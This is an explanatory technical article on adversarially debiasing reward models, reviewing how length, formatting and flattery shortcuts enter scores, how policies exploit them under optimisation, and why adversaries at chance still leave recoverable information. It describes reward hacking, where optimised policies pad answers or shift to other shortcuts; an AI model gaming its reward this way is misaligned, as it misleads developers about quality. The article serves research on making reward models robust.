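# Adversarial debiasing of reward models: stability, failure modes and tests for hidden shortcuts

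## What is adversarial debiasing, and what counts as dropping a shortcut?

Adversarial debiasing trains a neural network so that its output or internal state carries no information about an attribute that should not affect it. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from that output or state, while the first learns both to do its own task and to make the adversary's prediction fail. Researchers developed the method for image recognition and for fairness in classifiers. Some have since applied it to reward models, which give each response to a prompt a single score that stands in for human preference when developers train a chatbot. Here the attribute is a shortcut, such as length or flattering phrasing, which predicts preference in the training data but is not what the score should measure. Few groups have trained reward models against an adversary, and most of the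 evidence about the method comes from other kinds of network.

### How a shortcut gets into the score

A reward model usually starts as a language model that already follows instructions. Developers keep its encoder, the part that turns text into a vector of hidden states, and add a reward head that turns that vector into one number. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the head as typically a single linear layer, so the score is a weighted sum of the hidden states.

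The training data come in pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a label for the preferred one. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The preference loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the actual choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when the rejected response leads by 2. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

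That loss does not distinguish a good reason for winning from an accidental one. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of length: graders often prefer detailed responses, and detail takes more words. If the reward model gives length a weight w and all scores start equal, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is minus half the average amount by which winners are longer than losers. So if winners are longer on average, the first training step raises w.

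*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) takes the analysis further for direct preference optimization, which applies the same logistic loss to a language model without a separate reward model. In the paper's log-linear setting, the model can learn a shortcut in two ways. Preferred responses may have more of the shortcut on average, or differences in the shortcut may correlate with differences in quality, so that the shortcut gets some of the credit. Both are properties of the distribution the pairs are drawn from, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't remove the problem.

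*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) plants a shortcut in semi-synthetic data. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opens the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected one in the other 20%. A score based only on this phrase would do best by adding log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, to responses that open with it. By that calculation, the average loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.50 without using the rest of the response.

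Deployed reward models are also biased by length, though not all in the same direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five of them grade-school maths problems and checked how often each preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one when the correct answer was concise (171 words on average) and when it was padded (477 words). All five had a statistically significant length bias. The oldest design favoured the padded answers, while several newer models penalised them, apparently because their developers had curated the training data against verbosity. Evaluation data have the problem too. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.0 for length in the "Ties" part of the benchmark RewardBench 2, whose construction was supposed to be label-neutral.

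### Why a small dependence matters

A length bias matters mainly because developers optimise a policy, the language model that writes the responses, against the reward model's score. They use reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which means sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The bias would do little harm if the reward model only ranked a fixed set of answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human graders, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell. More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the useful amount of optimisation, measured as the policy's divergence from its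 starting point, grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the data therefore adds about 0.7 nats, whereas best-of-100 alone produces a divergence of 3.6 nats.

Length is easy to exploit because a policy controls it directly. In an experiment in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), responses became 35% shorter when the reward had no length correction and 34% longer when it had the full correction. The score came from a critic network, not a preference reward model, but the policy faces the same incentive. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from a preference reward model's score. Responses shortened as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and lost accuracy on open-ended factual questions, so optimization had shifted to another shortcut.

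A toy model puts numbers on this, and it is simple enough to check by hand. Let the score be

r = q + wℓ

where quality q has variance σ², length ℓ has variance 1, and the two are independent with mean zero. The covariance of score and length is w. The variance of the score is w² + σ². A linear probe, meaning a straight-line predictor of length from the score, therefore explains the share

w²/(w² + σ²)

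of the variance in length. Gao and colleagues derive the matching result for selection: when a proxy equals true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, optimisation divides between the two in proportion to their variances. Here the "noise" is wℓ, so length takes exactly the share that the probe explains.

With normal distributions and σ² = 1, best-of-100 gives the following averages, in standard deviations from the mean of an unselected response.

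| Weight w | Share the probe explains | Length of the selected response | Quality of the selected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

In the second row, the probe explains only 1% of the variance, yet selection still moves length by a quarter of a standard deviation, because the shift grows with the square root of that share. In the toy model, quality always rises with more selection, so the model cannot reproduce the later fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed. That fall must come from something other than independent normal noise.

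### The objective, and one training step

Adversarial debiasing adds a term to the preference loss. Write L_pref for that loss and L_adv for the adversary's error in predicting the shortcut. The standard objective is

min over encoder and head, max over adversary: L_pref − λ·L_adv

Because L_adv has a minus sign, the adversary maximises the whole expression by reducing its own error, and the encoder minimises it by increasing that error. The adversarial weight λ sets how much increasing the adversary's error counts for the encoder relative to the rest of the expression.

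Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced this form in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, for image classifiers that had to work on a new kind of image. Their adversary predicted from the hidden features which of two collections an image came from. They also introduced the gradient reversal layer, which lets ordinary gradient descent optimize the objective. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary, passes values forward unchanged, and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back.

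In a one-step example, one hidden unit stores length multiplied by u, and the adversary multiplies that unit by v to estimate length. If length has variance 1, the adversary's mean squared error is (1 − uv)². The step starts at u = 1 and v = 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1.

1. The forward pass gives an adversary error of 0.25. The head also produces its scores, and with them the preference loss.
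2. The error's slope in v is −1, so the adversary moves v up to 0.6 and predicts length better.
3. The error's slope in u is −0.5, which means that a larger u would help the adversary. The reversal layer turns this into +0.5λ before it reaches the encoder.
4. The preference loss sends its own gradient to u. Say it is −0.8, because length predicts the label and the head makes use of the unit.
5. The encoder adds the two. With λ = 1 the sum is −0.3 and u grows to 1.03. With λ = 2 the sum is +0.2 and u shrinks to 0.98.

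At the smaller weight, the encoder stores slightly more information about length than before, even with the adversary. The head receives gradients only from the preference loss, not from the adversary.

Implementations differ in where they apply λ. In a later version of the method, described in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and λ multiplies the adversary's loss. The encoder receives the same gradient either way, but in the later version λ also scales the adversary's steps under plain gradient descent.

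In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) applied the idea to fairness and moved the adversary to the network's output. Before reversing the adversary's gradient, they also remove the component of the predictor's gradient that lies along it, because otherwise a step that improves task performance can also help the adversary. Reward-model versions vary further. In the one by Yang and colleagues, the adversary predicts preference from a part of the representation meant to hold only irrelevant attributes.

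### Three kinds of invariance

People who say a model no longer uses a shortcut, such as length, may mean any of three things. Representation invariance means the hidden states carry no information about the shortcut. Score invariance means the score carries no information about the shortcut, even if the hidden states do. Counterfactual invariance means the score stays the same when someone edits only the shortcut in a response.

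If a reward model's hidden states are invariant to a shortcut, its score is too, because the head computes the score from the hidden states and cannot add information that they lack. Li and colleagues use this fact, known as the data-processing inequality, to justify debiasing a reward model through its hidden states. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent proof for classifiers.

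The converse does not hold. Suppose the encoder in the toy model stores q and ℓ in separate units, and the head gives them weights 1 and w. If w is zero, the score is pure quality, and nobody can read length from it. Yet a fresh probe, a predictor trained from scratch on the hidden states after the reward model is frozen, recovers length perfectly because the encoder still stores it.

Real networks routinely store information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence classifiers on data in which every sentence was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. For one architecture, probes then recovered tense from the hidden states 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% after training on ordinary data of the same size and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors.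 In a companion experiment, replacing them with random vectors lowered accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. Reward models inherit far more from pretraining than those classifiers did, so they are likely to store length whether or not the head needs it.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited only the linear heads of five reward models to reduce their dependence on attributes such as length and confidence. Average accuracy on a benchmark of hard cases, where style favors the worse response, rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. They did not change the encoder, so a probe on the hidden states would give exactly the same results as before. A survey of interpretability methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), makes the general point that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode.

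Unlike the other two criteria, which are statistical, counterfactual invariance concerns edits to an item. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define a predictor as invariant if its output on an item stays the same when the attribute's value changes. They show that independence of output and attribute is necessary for this under some causal structures, but not sufficient in general.

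Counterfactual invariance and zero correlation with length are different requirements when quality and length are correlated. If quality and length in the toy model have covariance c instead of being independent, perhaps because careful writers produce answers that are both better and longer, then a reward model that scores pure quality has a score that correlates with length. It is still counterfactually invariant, since padding doesn't change the score. A reward model that scores q − cℓ has exactly zero covariance with length, but it subtracts c for every unit of padding.

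| What the encoder stores and the head scores | Representation invariance | Score invariance | Counterfactual invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores q and ℓ, scores q; the two independent | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Stores q and ℓ, scores q; the two correlated | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Stores only q − cℓ and scores it; the two correlated, jointly normal | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Zhang and colleagues obtained the third pattern in a simulation. Their ordinary classifier gave a weight of +0.7 to the protected attribute and +0.7 to a second input correlated with it. After adversarial training the weights were −0.6 and +0.6, so the output became independent of the attribute because the model penalised it. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the attribute is edited. If only the attribute changes, the output changes too. But in the simulation the attribute also influenced the second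 input, and if that input is allowed to change with it, as Veitch and colleagues' definition requires, the two effects cancel. For length, the corresponding choice is between padding an answer with empty words and asking its writer for a fuller one. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues found to penalise verbosity fail the padding version, which is why Fein and colleagues aimed for scores that don't vary with length when correctness is fixed.

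Counterfactual invariance is hard to train for directly. Wang and colleagues define a debiased reward model as one that is counterfactually invariant, but settle for enforcing independence because, they argue, it is hard to write the 50-word counterpart of a 100-word answer. Testing for counterfactual invariance is more practical. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the chosen response to neutralise formatting, verbosity or tone, and measures how much its reward margin over the rejected response changes.

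An adversary that takes the hidden states as input trains the reward model for representation invariance, and one that takes the score as input trains it for score invariance. Neither trains it for counterfactual invariance, even though, of the three, that corresponds most closely to what a policy can exploit by padding or trimming its answers.

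## What happened when reward models were trained against an adversary?

Four systems published in 2025 and 2026 train a reward model against a second network: DIR (Li and colleagues), CausalRM (Yang and colleagues), FiMi-RM (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*) and *GUARD* (from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop). In each case, the developers report less bias than with ordinary training. But the four adversaries are built to detect different things in different places, and the developers measured the results in different ways, so success with one design is weak evidence about the others. The main experiments on DIR, CausalRM and FiMi-RM use language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they provide direct but limited evidence about reward models.

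### What each adversary reads

DIR's adversary is a two-layer classifier that predicts whether the chosen response in a training pair is longer than the rejected one. Its input is the chosen response's hidden-state vector minus the rejected response's. Li and colleagues used a yes-or-no label for length because they considered an exact token count too hard to predict from hidden states. They also tried giving the classifier both vectors side by side, but subtracting them worked slightly better overall, with 83.6% accuracy against 78.9% on the hard chat comparisons of the benchmark RewardBench. Subtracting also halves the size of the classifier's input.

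On every batch, the classifier first takes one or more steps at a learning rate of 0.001. The reward model then takes one step at an initial rate of 0.000002, which is 500 times smaller. The classifier's rate is higher because DIR's loss uses the classifier to estimate how much the hidden states reveal about length, and a poor classifier would make that estimate inaccurate.

CausalRM linearly projects the hidden state into 128 numbers that Yang and colleagues call causal and 512 that they call non-causal, with some random noise added during training. The reward head uses only the causal numbers. The adversary is a single linear layer that receives only the non-causal numbers, through a gradient reversal layer, and predicts which response people preferred.

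The training objective also penalises each half for the information it carries and includes a reconstruction loss, which requires a linear decoder to rebuild the original hidden state from the two halves combined. All parts update together on every batch, at a single learning rate of 0.000009. The main attraction of the design is that nobody has to label the shortcut or even know what it is.

FiMi-RM reverses the direction of prediction. Its second network predicts the score from the token count alone, expanded into 32 features, without access to the response or the hidden states. Training starts with an ordinary reward model that still has its length bias. The second network then learns the curve relating length to score, after which the two models train alternately for 8 steps each. The second network maximises the absolute correlation between its prediction and the actual score. The reward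 model minimises its preference loss plus that same absolute correlation, weighted equally, so there is no λ to tune.

The FiMi-RM network is an adversary in a looser sense, since it detects the score's dependence on the shortcut rather than predicting the shortcut. At best, training against it makes the average score the same at every length. That is weaker than score invariance, because the spread of scores could still vary with length, and best-of-n favours whichever group has the wider spread.

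| System | What the adversary reads | What it predicts | How updates alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | Difference between two responses' hidden states | Which response is longer | Classifier steps, then one reward-model step, on each batch |
| CausalRM | The 512 numbers that the reward head can't read | Which response people preferred | All parts together |
| FiMi-RM | Length | The score | Swap every 8 steps |

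*GUARD* uses adversarial training to minimise the information that reward scores carry about harm categories, the labels that experts use to sort unsafe responses by type. According to the abstract, bias was near neutral on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two tests for social stereotypes, and disparity between categories fell after reinforcement learning on one dataset of human preferences. The method also handled 19 categories in another dataset. A closely matching position paper, *Idea*, lists reward hacking and scaling the adversary to larger models as open problems.

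Harm categories are also awkward to treat as a shortcut because some harms are worse than others. If a reward model scores severity correctly, its scores will usually carry some information about the category, and removing all of that information would remove part of what the scores should measure.

### A sign that conflicts with the aim

DIR's debiasing loss, as printed, would train the encoder to make length easier to read. The loss builds on CLUB, an estimator that gives an upper bound on mutual information when the classifier is accurate. Write H for the difference vector, b for the length label, and q(b|H) for the probability that the classifier gives to that label. Over a batch, the estimate is

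I_CLUB = average over i of [ log q(b_i|H_i) − average over j of log q(b_j|H_i) ]

Suppose the chosen response is longer in half of the pairs. If the classifier always gives probability 0.9 to the right label, the estimate I_CLUB is half of log 9, or 1.10. If the classifier can only guess, I_CLUB is 0. The encoder must therefore lower I_CLUB to hide length.

Li and colleagues define the debiasing loss as minus this estimate and train the reward model to minimise the preference loss plus λ times the debiasing loss. The debiasing loss is −1.10 with the confident classifier and 0 with the guessing one, so minimising it pushes the reward model towards the case where the classifier is confident. The minus sign appears in both the equation and the step-by-step algorithm, but Li and colleagues state the opposite goal in the surrounding text.

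The results suggest that the sign is wrong only in the write-up, because the correlation between length and score falls as λ grows, as it should with the correct sign. This isn't proof, because the correlation involves the score and not what the encoder stores. The sign in the published training code would settle the question. A new probe trained to predict length from the hidden states of DIR and of an ordinary reward model would also settle it, but Li and colleagues report no such probe. DIR therefore trains for representation invariance, but the evidence covers only scores and policies.

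CausalRM has a smaller version of the same problem. Its objective subtracts the adversary's loss, and its algorithm also applies a gradient reversal layer to that loss. A literal implementation would flip the sign twice, training the adversary to increase its own loss and the encoder to reduce it. The paper's architecture diagram adds the loss, as a reversal layer requires, so this too looks like a notation error.

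### Length, bold text and flattery in the scores

DIR only slightly reduced the correlation between length and score. Li and colleagues trained reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs and measured the correlation on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can tell substance from style. It was 0.533 with ordinary training and 0.468 with DIR, the lowest of the methods they compared. A linear fit on the score would therefore explain 28% of the variance in length with ordinary training and 22% with DIR. In the toy model with independent quality and length, best-of-100 would raise length by 1.34 standard deviations with ordinary training and 1.17 with DIR.

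The effect on selection could be larger or smaller than the correlation suggests. A correlation across a whole benchmark includes differences between prompts, because some questions call for long answers and pairwise comparisons do not determine each prompt's baseline score. These differences do not affect which response wins for a given prompt. DIR's adversary cannot detect them either, because subtracting one response's vector from the other's removes much of what the two share.

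The direction of the original bias is also odd, because the finished model's scores rose with length even though the chosen examples in the training data were shorter on average. They averaged 623 tokens, against 707 for the rejected ones (prompts included), so the first training step should have lowered the weight on length. The weight on length may have risen because length is associated with quality, or the pattern may come from the starting model or from differences between prompts.

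The result was much clearer for formatting. Li and colleagues added planted pairs to a set of 71,600 preference pairs. In each planted pair, the preferred response was a copy of the other with bold text or list formatting added. Bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training set and list pairs 1.4%, which was enough to make an ordinary reward model prefer bold responses 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal 50%.

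The planted shortcut was easier to remove than length. The two responses in a planted pair had the same content, so their formatting was unrelated to quality, and the encoder could drop it without losing anything useful. Deleting the planted pairs worked just as well on this measure, with 49.0% for bold and 52.5% for lists. But DIR was more accurate than deletion in all four RewardBench categories. It also beat ordinary training in three of them, though in the fourth it scored 93.0%, compared with 98.3% for ordinary training.

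A win rate of 50% can also hide a dependence on formatting. A reward model that adds a point for bold text on half of the prompts and subtracts a point on the other half would have a win rate of exactly 50%, but a policy could learn which prompts reward bold text. The average absolute change in score when someone adds or removes the formatting would reveal this dependence.

Results for flattery were mixed. Li and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right." into some of the training responses, varying the share of pairs with the phrase and how often it appeared in the chosen response. They then tested each reward model on natural pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response. In the harshest mixture, 80% of pairs contained the phrase, and 70% of those had it in the chosen response. The ordinary model trained on that mixture was 86.4% accurate on natural pairs and 79.7% accurate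 on pairs with the added phrase, while DIR scored 87.2% and 86.2%.

A score that ignored the phrase would be equally accurate on both kinds of pair, whichever way the training data leaned. Averaged over all nine mixtures, the accuracy gap between them is 3.5 points for the ordinary model and 3.0 for DIR. In one mixture, where the phrase appeared mostly in rejected responses, DIR's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 93.9% when the phrase was present, a bigger change than the ordinary model's. DIR seems to have learned to penalise the phrase there. Some of this may be noise, since the overall accuracies look like weighted averages of two separate groups of pairs, not two versions of the same group. Even so, much of DIR's advantage in this test comes from higher accuracy in general, and only part from indifference to flattery.

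FiMi-RM's results separate length bias from accuracy more directly. Zhao and colleagues trained on 30,000 pairs of dialogue responses and split the test set by whether the chosen response was longer, which it was in 58% of cases. They compared FiMi-RM with ordinary training and with ODIN, a reward model with no adversary and separate heads for quality and length.

| Starting model and method | All pairs (%) | Chosen response longer (%) | Chosen response shorter (%) |
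|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.14 | 80.72 | 56.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.08 | 78.61 | 59.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.75 | 73.60 | 65.70 |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.42 | 80.86 | 47.63 |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.81 | 76.81 | 56.69 |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.34 | 69.07 | 66.38 |

FiMi-RM shrank the gap between the two groups from 24 points to 8 with Qwen, and from 33 to less than 3 with Gemma. Overall accuracy, in the first column, doesn't show this effect. It hardly changed because the reward model's gains on one group offset its losses on the other.

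In the curve that the small network learned before debiasing, scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in places declined slightly. This may explain why a fixed penalty per token falls short, since a penalty that suits short responses is too harsh on long ones. Zhao and colleagues caution that people often prefer detailed answers for good reason, so requiring equal accuracy in the two groups, or zero correlation, may go too far. As with DIR, their measurements cover only the score, so what the encoder still stores is unknown.

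### Does hiding preference from one half clean the other?

CausalRM splits the representation into a causal half, which the reward head reads, and a non-causal half, which it doesn't. The adversary tries to predict preference, rather than length or flattery, from the non-causal half. This is meant to move whatever matters for the reward into the causal half and leave length in the other. But length is a shortcut because it also predicts preference, so adversarial training pushes it out of the non-causal half along with quality. The reconstruction loss still requires the two halves together to retain length, which leaves only the causal half to hold it, and there the preference loss encourages the reward head to use it.

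A calculation with two variables shows how little the objective settles. Suppose the hidden state holds only quality q and length ℓ, and that chosen responses exceed rejected ones by 1 unit of quality and 0.5 units of length on average. A linear adversary trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can do no better than guess if, and only if, its input has the same average for chosen and rejected responses. This mixture meets the condition:

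t = ℓ − 0.5q

Let the non-causal half store t, and let the causal half store s = q + 0.3ℓ, a length-biased score that an ordinary reward model might learn. The decoder can recover both variables:

q = (s − 0.3t)/1.15 and ℓ = t + 0.5q

The adversary does no better than chance and reconstruction is perfect, but the score is exactly as biased as before. A clean split, in which the causal half stores only q, does equally well on both terms. Only the preference loss distinguishes the two solutions, and it is lower for the score that fits the labels better. If graders gave credit for length, that is the biased score. The penalties on information don't help much, since they apply to quality and length alike.

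Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about recovering the true reward-relevant factors, but it assumes, among other things, that the learned representation has the same distribution across environments that differ only in their spurious attributes. No term in the training loss enforces this, and the training data carry no environment labels, so the theorem does not show that training will produce such a representation.

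The measurements go against the argument. Yang and colleagues measured sensitivity to length by grouping correct maths solutions by length and taking the standard deviation of the groups' average normalised scores. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.13 for the same system without its adversary. It was 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for the independence penalty of Wang and colleagues, which does require the shortcut to be specified in advance. In this setting, the usual bias was against long responses.

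They also planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in dialogue data. In training, it opened the chosen response with probability 0.8 and the rejected one with probability 0.2, while the test data contained it equally often in both. According to the argument, this is the kind of shortcut that will move into the causal half.

| Version | Maths, familiar data (%) | Maths, new data (%) | Planted phrase, familiar data (%) | Planted phrase, new data (%) |
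|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |
| Without the adversary | 67.0 | 81.5 | 67.3 | 57.2 |
| Without reconstruction | 68.5 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 58.6 |
| Without the split into halves | 66.1 | 82.5 | 66.8 | 57.3 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.9 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 53.9 |

On maths, removing the adversary lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on familiar data and 4.1 points on new data. Repeated runs of the full system differed by only about 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. More important for the argument, removing reconstruction made the model slightly less robust to the planted phrase. If reconstruction drove the phrase into the half that the head reads, removing it should have made the model more robust.

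The table also shows that the adversary accounts for only part of CausalRM's advantage on familiar data with the planted phrase. CausalRM beats the ordinary reward model there by 11.4 points with the adversary and 8.1 without it. On maths, the version without an adversary does worse than the ordinary reward model. The adversary may repair damage that the rest of the design causes, or the other settings may suit only the complete system. Removing the penalties on information hurt more than removing the adversary, by as much as 11.0 points on new maths data.

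An effect on the encoder that both halves share could reconcile the calculation with the measurements. The reversed gradient passes through the non-causal half into this encoder, which Yang and colleagues fine-tune in full. A linear adversary finds simple cues first, such as a fixed opening phrase, and the encoder may then weaken that cue in both halves, including the one the head reads. If so, CausalRM works for a different reason than its name implies, and it should also weaken the encoder's representation of those aspects of real quality that a linear layer can easily detect.

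A fresh probe for length or for the planted phrase would decide between these accounts. It should read each half and the shared hidden state, in models trained with and without the adversary:

- If the shortcut moved into the causal half, the probe will find more of it there when the adversary is present.
- If the split works as intended, the causal half will hold little of the shortcut and the non-causal half a lot.
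- If the encoder weakened the cue everywhere, the probe will do worse on both halves and on the shared hidden state.

Yang and colleagues report no such probe in the main text or the appendices. In their closest test, they changed only the final answer of a maths solution. When a correct answer became wrong, CausalRM lowered the score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. That is good evidence that the score depends on correctness, but it doesn't show whether the score also depends on length.

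### Setting the weight, and using two adversaries at once

Li and colleagues tried seven values of λ for DIR, from 0.1 to 10. At 0.1, the reward model behaved much like an ordinary one. At 10, the correlation with length was lowest, but accuracy on RewardBench dropped sharply. They chose λ = 1, which gave the highest RewardBench accuracy.

The same two models compared differently on RM-Bench, which contains plain and elaborate versions of each answer. Its hard comparisons set a plain good answer against an elaborate bad one, and its easy comparisons do the reverse, so a reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on both. With λ = 1, DIR was right on 88.9% of the easy comparisons and 47.9% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. With λ = 10, it was right on 74.9% and 64.4%, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 70.2% against 69.4%.

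So the recommended setting leaves most of the dependence on style in place, and the setting that removes most of it lowers accuracy on RewardBench, the benchmark Li and colleagues used to choose. Some of that drop may come from losing preference signal, and some from losing a shortcut that happens to work on RewardBench, since evaluation sets can favour style too. The accuracy figures alone don't show how much each contributes.

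Yang and colleagues found that CausalRM's accuracy on maths was stable with an adversarial weight between 0.01 and 0.1 (the default is 0.05) and declined at 0.2. They separately varied the strength of the gradient reversal layer, and accuracy was stable from 0.25 to 2. The adversary's effect on the encoder depends on the product of these two numbers. Multiplying the second range by the default weight gives 0.0125 to 0.1, almost the same interval as the first, so the two experiments appear to show the same stable range for the adversary's overall strength. These values can't be compared with DIR's, whose loss has a different scale. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether sensitivity to length stays low across the whole range.

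A real reward model has several shortcuts, so Li and colleagues also ran DIR with two adversaries, one for length and one for flattery, each with λ = 1. The planted phrase appeared in 40% or 80% of the training pairs, and in 70% of those pairs it was in the chosen response.

| Share of pairs with the phrase | Method | Correlation of length and score | Accuracy when the rejected response flatters (%) | Accuracy on RM-Bench (%) |
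|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Ordinary | 0.481 | 82.6 | 67.3 |
| 40% | One adversary, for the shortcut measured | 0.424 | 88.6 | 68.4 (length) |
| 40% | Both adversaries | 0.445 | 84.4 | 70.0 |
| 80% | Ordinary | 0.467 | 79.7 | 65.8 |
| 80% | One adversary, for the shortcut measured | 0.408 | 86.2 | 68.5 (length) |
| 80% | Both adversaries | 0.424 | 85.1 | 68.9 |

Each adversary had a smaller effect when combined with the other than when used alone. When 40% of pairs contained the phrase, the flattery adversary alone gained 6.0 points on the flattery test, but the combination gained only 1.8. The combination kept a little under two thirds of the reduction in length correlation. When 80% of pairs contained the phrase, it kept most of both effects. At both percentages, accuracy on RM-Bench was highest with both adversaries.

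Li and colleagues call this a controlled trade-off and say that the gradients don't conflict. The numbers are compatible with that but don't establish it, because the angle between the two adversaries' gradients could be measured and the paper doesn't report it. The comparison also omits how the reward model trained only against length did on the flattery test. That result would show whether a length adversary shifts optimisation onto another shortcut, as Lamparth and colleagues saw a length penalty do.

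### What policies did with the debiased scores

Training a policy to maximise the reward model's score is the harder test. To test DIR, Li and colleagues trained policies on 20,000 prompts with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy that started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 679 tokens per response on the ArenaHard benchmark, compared with 754 for the baseline. This 10% reduction is consistent with the modest change in correlation. Adding DIR's term to direct preference optimization shortened responses by about 2%.

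The policy's average accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning benchmarks also rose, from 62.8% before reinforcement learning to 66.2%. TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, accounts for 2.6 of the 3.4 points, with accuracy rising from 32.6% to 55.9%. Four of the five other reward setups that Li and colleagues tested also raised TriviaQA accuracy, to between 47% and 52%, so the jump mostly reflects something other than the adversary. A plain length penalty lowered the nine-benchmark average to 61.4%, which at least suggests that DIR shortens responses with less harm to accuracy.

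Policies trained with CausalRM reached 74.0% accuracy on familiar maths problems and 89.6% on new ones, compared with 67.8% and 83.1% for those trained with the ordinary reward model. Yang and colleagues also tracked the reward model's score and the true accuracy through training. The two followed the same trend with CausalRM, but with the other reward models they drifted apart to varying degrees, which is the usual sign of overoptimisation. However, policies trained with GoalRM, which has no adversary and learns its representation by contrasting good and bad responses, came within 1.5 points of CausalRM's results on both sets of problems. The gain of about 6 points over the ordinary reward model can only be attributed to CausalRM's design as a whole, because Yang and colleagues ran their ablations on reward models only and nobody has reported results for a policy trained with CausalRM without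 its adversary.

FiMi-RM had the largest effect on length. Zhao and colleagues used best-of-8, a mild form of selection with a divergence of about 1.2 nats, a third of that for best-of-100. With Gemma, the responses FiMi-RM selected averaged 123 tokens, compared with 179 for the ordinary reward model, and their length-corrected win rate rose from 62.9% to 66.7%. With Qwen, the average fell from 148 tokens to 125, and the corrected win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%. ODIN selected even shorter responses with Qwen, averaging 115 tokens, but they won less often.

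When Zhao and colleagues used the reward models to relabel 8,000 pairs for direct preference optimization, the differences in length grew. The Qwen policy trained on FiMi-RM's labels wrote 174 tokens on average and had a corrected win rate of 62.2%, compared with 254 tokens and 58.6% for the one trained on the ordinary model's labels.

FiMi-RM may not need adversarial training to get these results. The network learns a length curve before debiasing starts, and the reward model could train against a frozen copy of that curve for the rest of the run. If the bias keeps its shape as it shrinks, the frozen curve would be enough, and the swaps every 8 steps would only add compute and a chance of cycling. If the reward model develops a differently shaped dependence on length, the swaps are essential. Zhao and colleagues report results only for the 8-step schedule.

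## When the adversary can no longer predict the shortcut, is the information gone?

The information usually remains. Researchers working with text, images, sensor data and gene expression have trained networks until the adversary did no better than guessing, then recovered the attribute with a newly trained probe. Chance-level performance shows only that one adversary, with its current weights, could not predict the attribute. None of these tests used a reward model, though a 2026 experiment on an 8-billion-parameter language model comes close.

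### The original test

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small classifiers on tweets. Some predicted whether a tweet's deleted emojis were positive or negative, and others predicted whether the tweet mentioned another user. The attributes to remove were the author's race, gender and age group. The race labels were estimated from location and wording, so they largely tracked dialect. Each attribute was split evenly and unrelated to the task label, so guessing the attribute would be right 50% of the time.

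The encoder was a single-layer LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. The adversary had one hidden layer and was connected to the encoder through a gradient reversal layer. In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to about 50% and stayed there; it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets, and this probe predicted race with 56.0% accuracy.

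| Task and attribute | Fresh probe, ordinary encoder (%) | Fresh probe, adversarially trained encoder (%) | Adversary's distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 1.0 |
| Mentions, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 3.9 |
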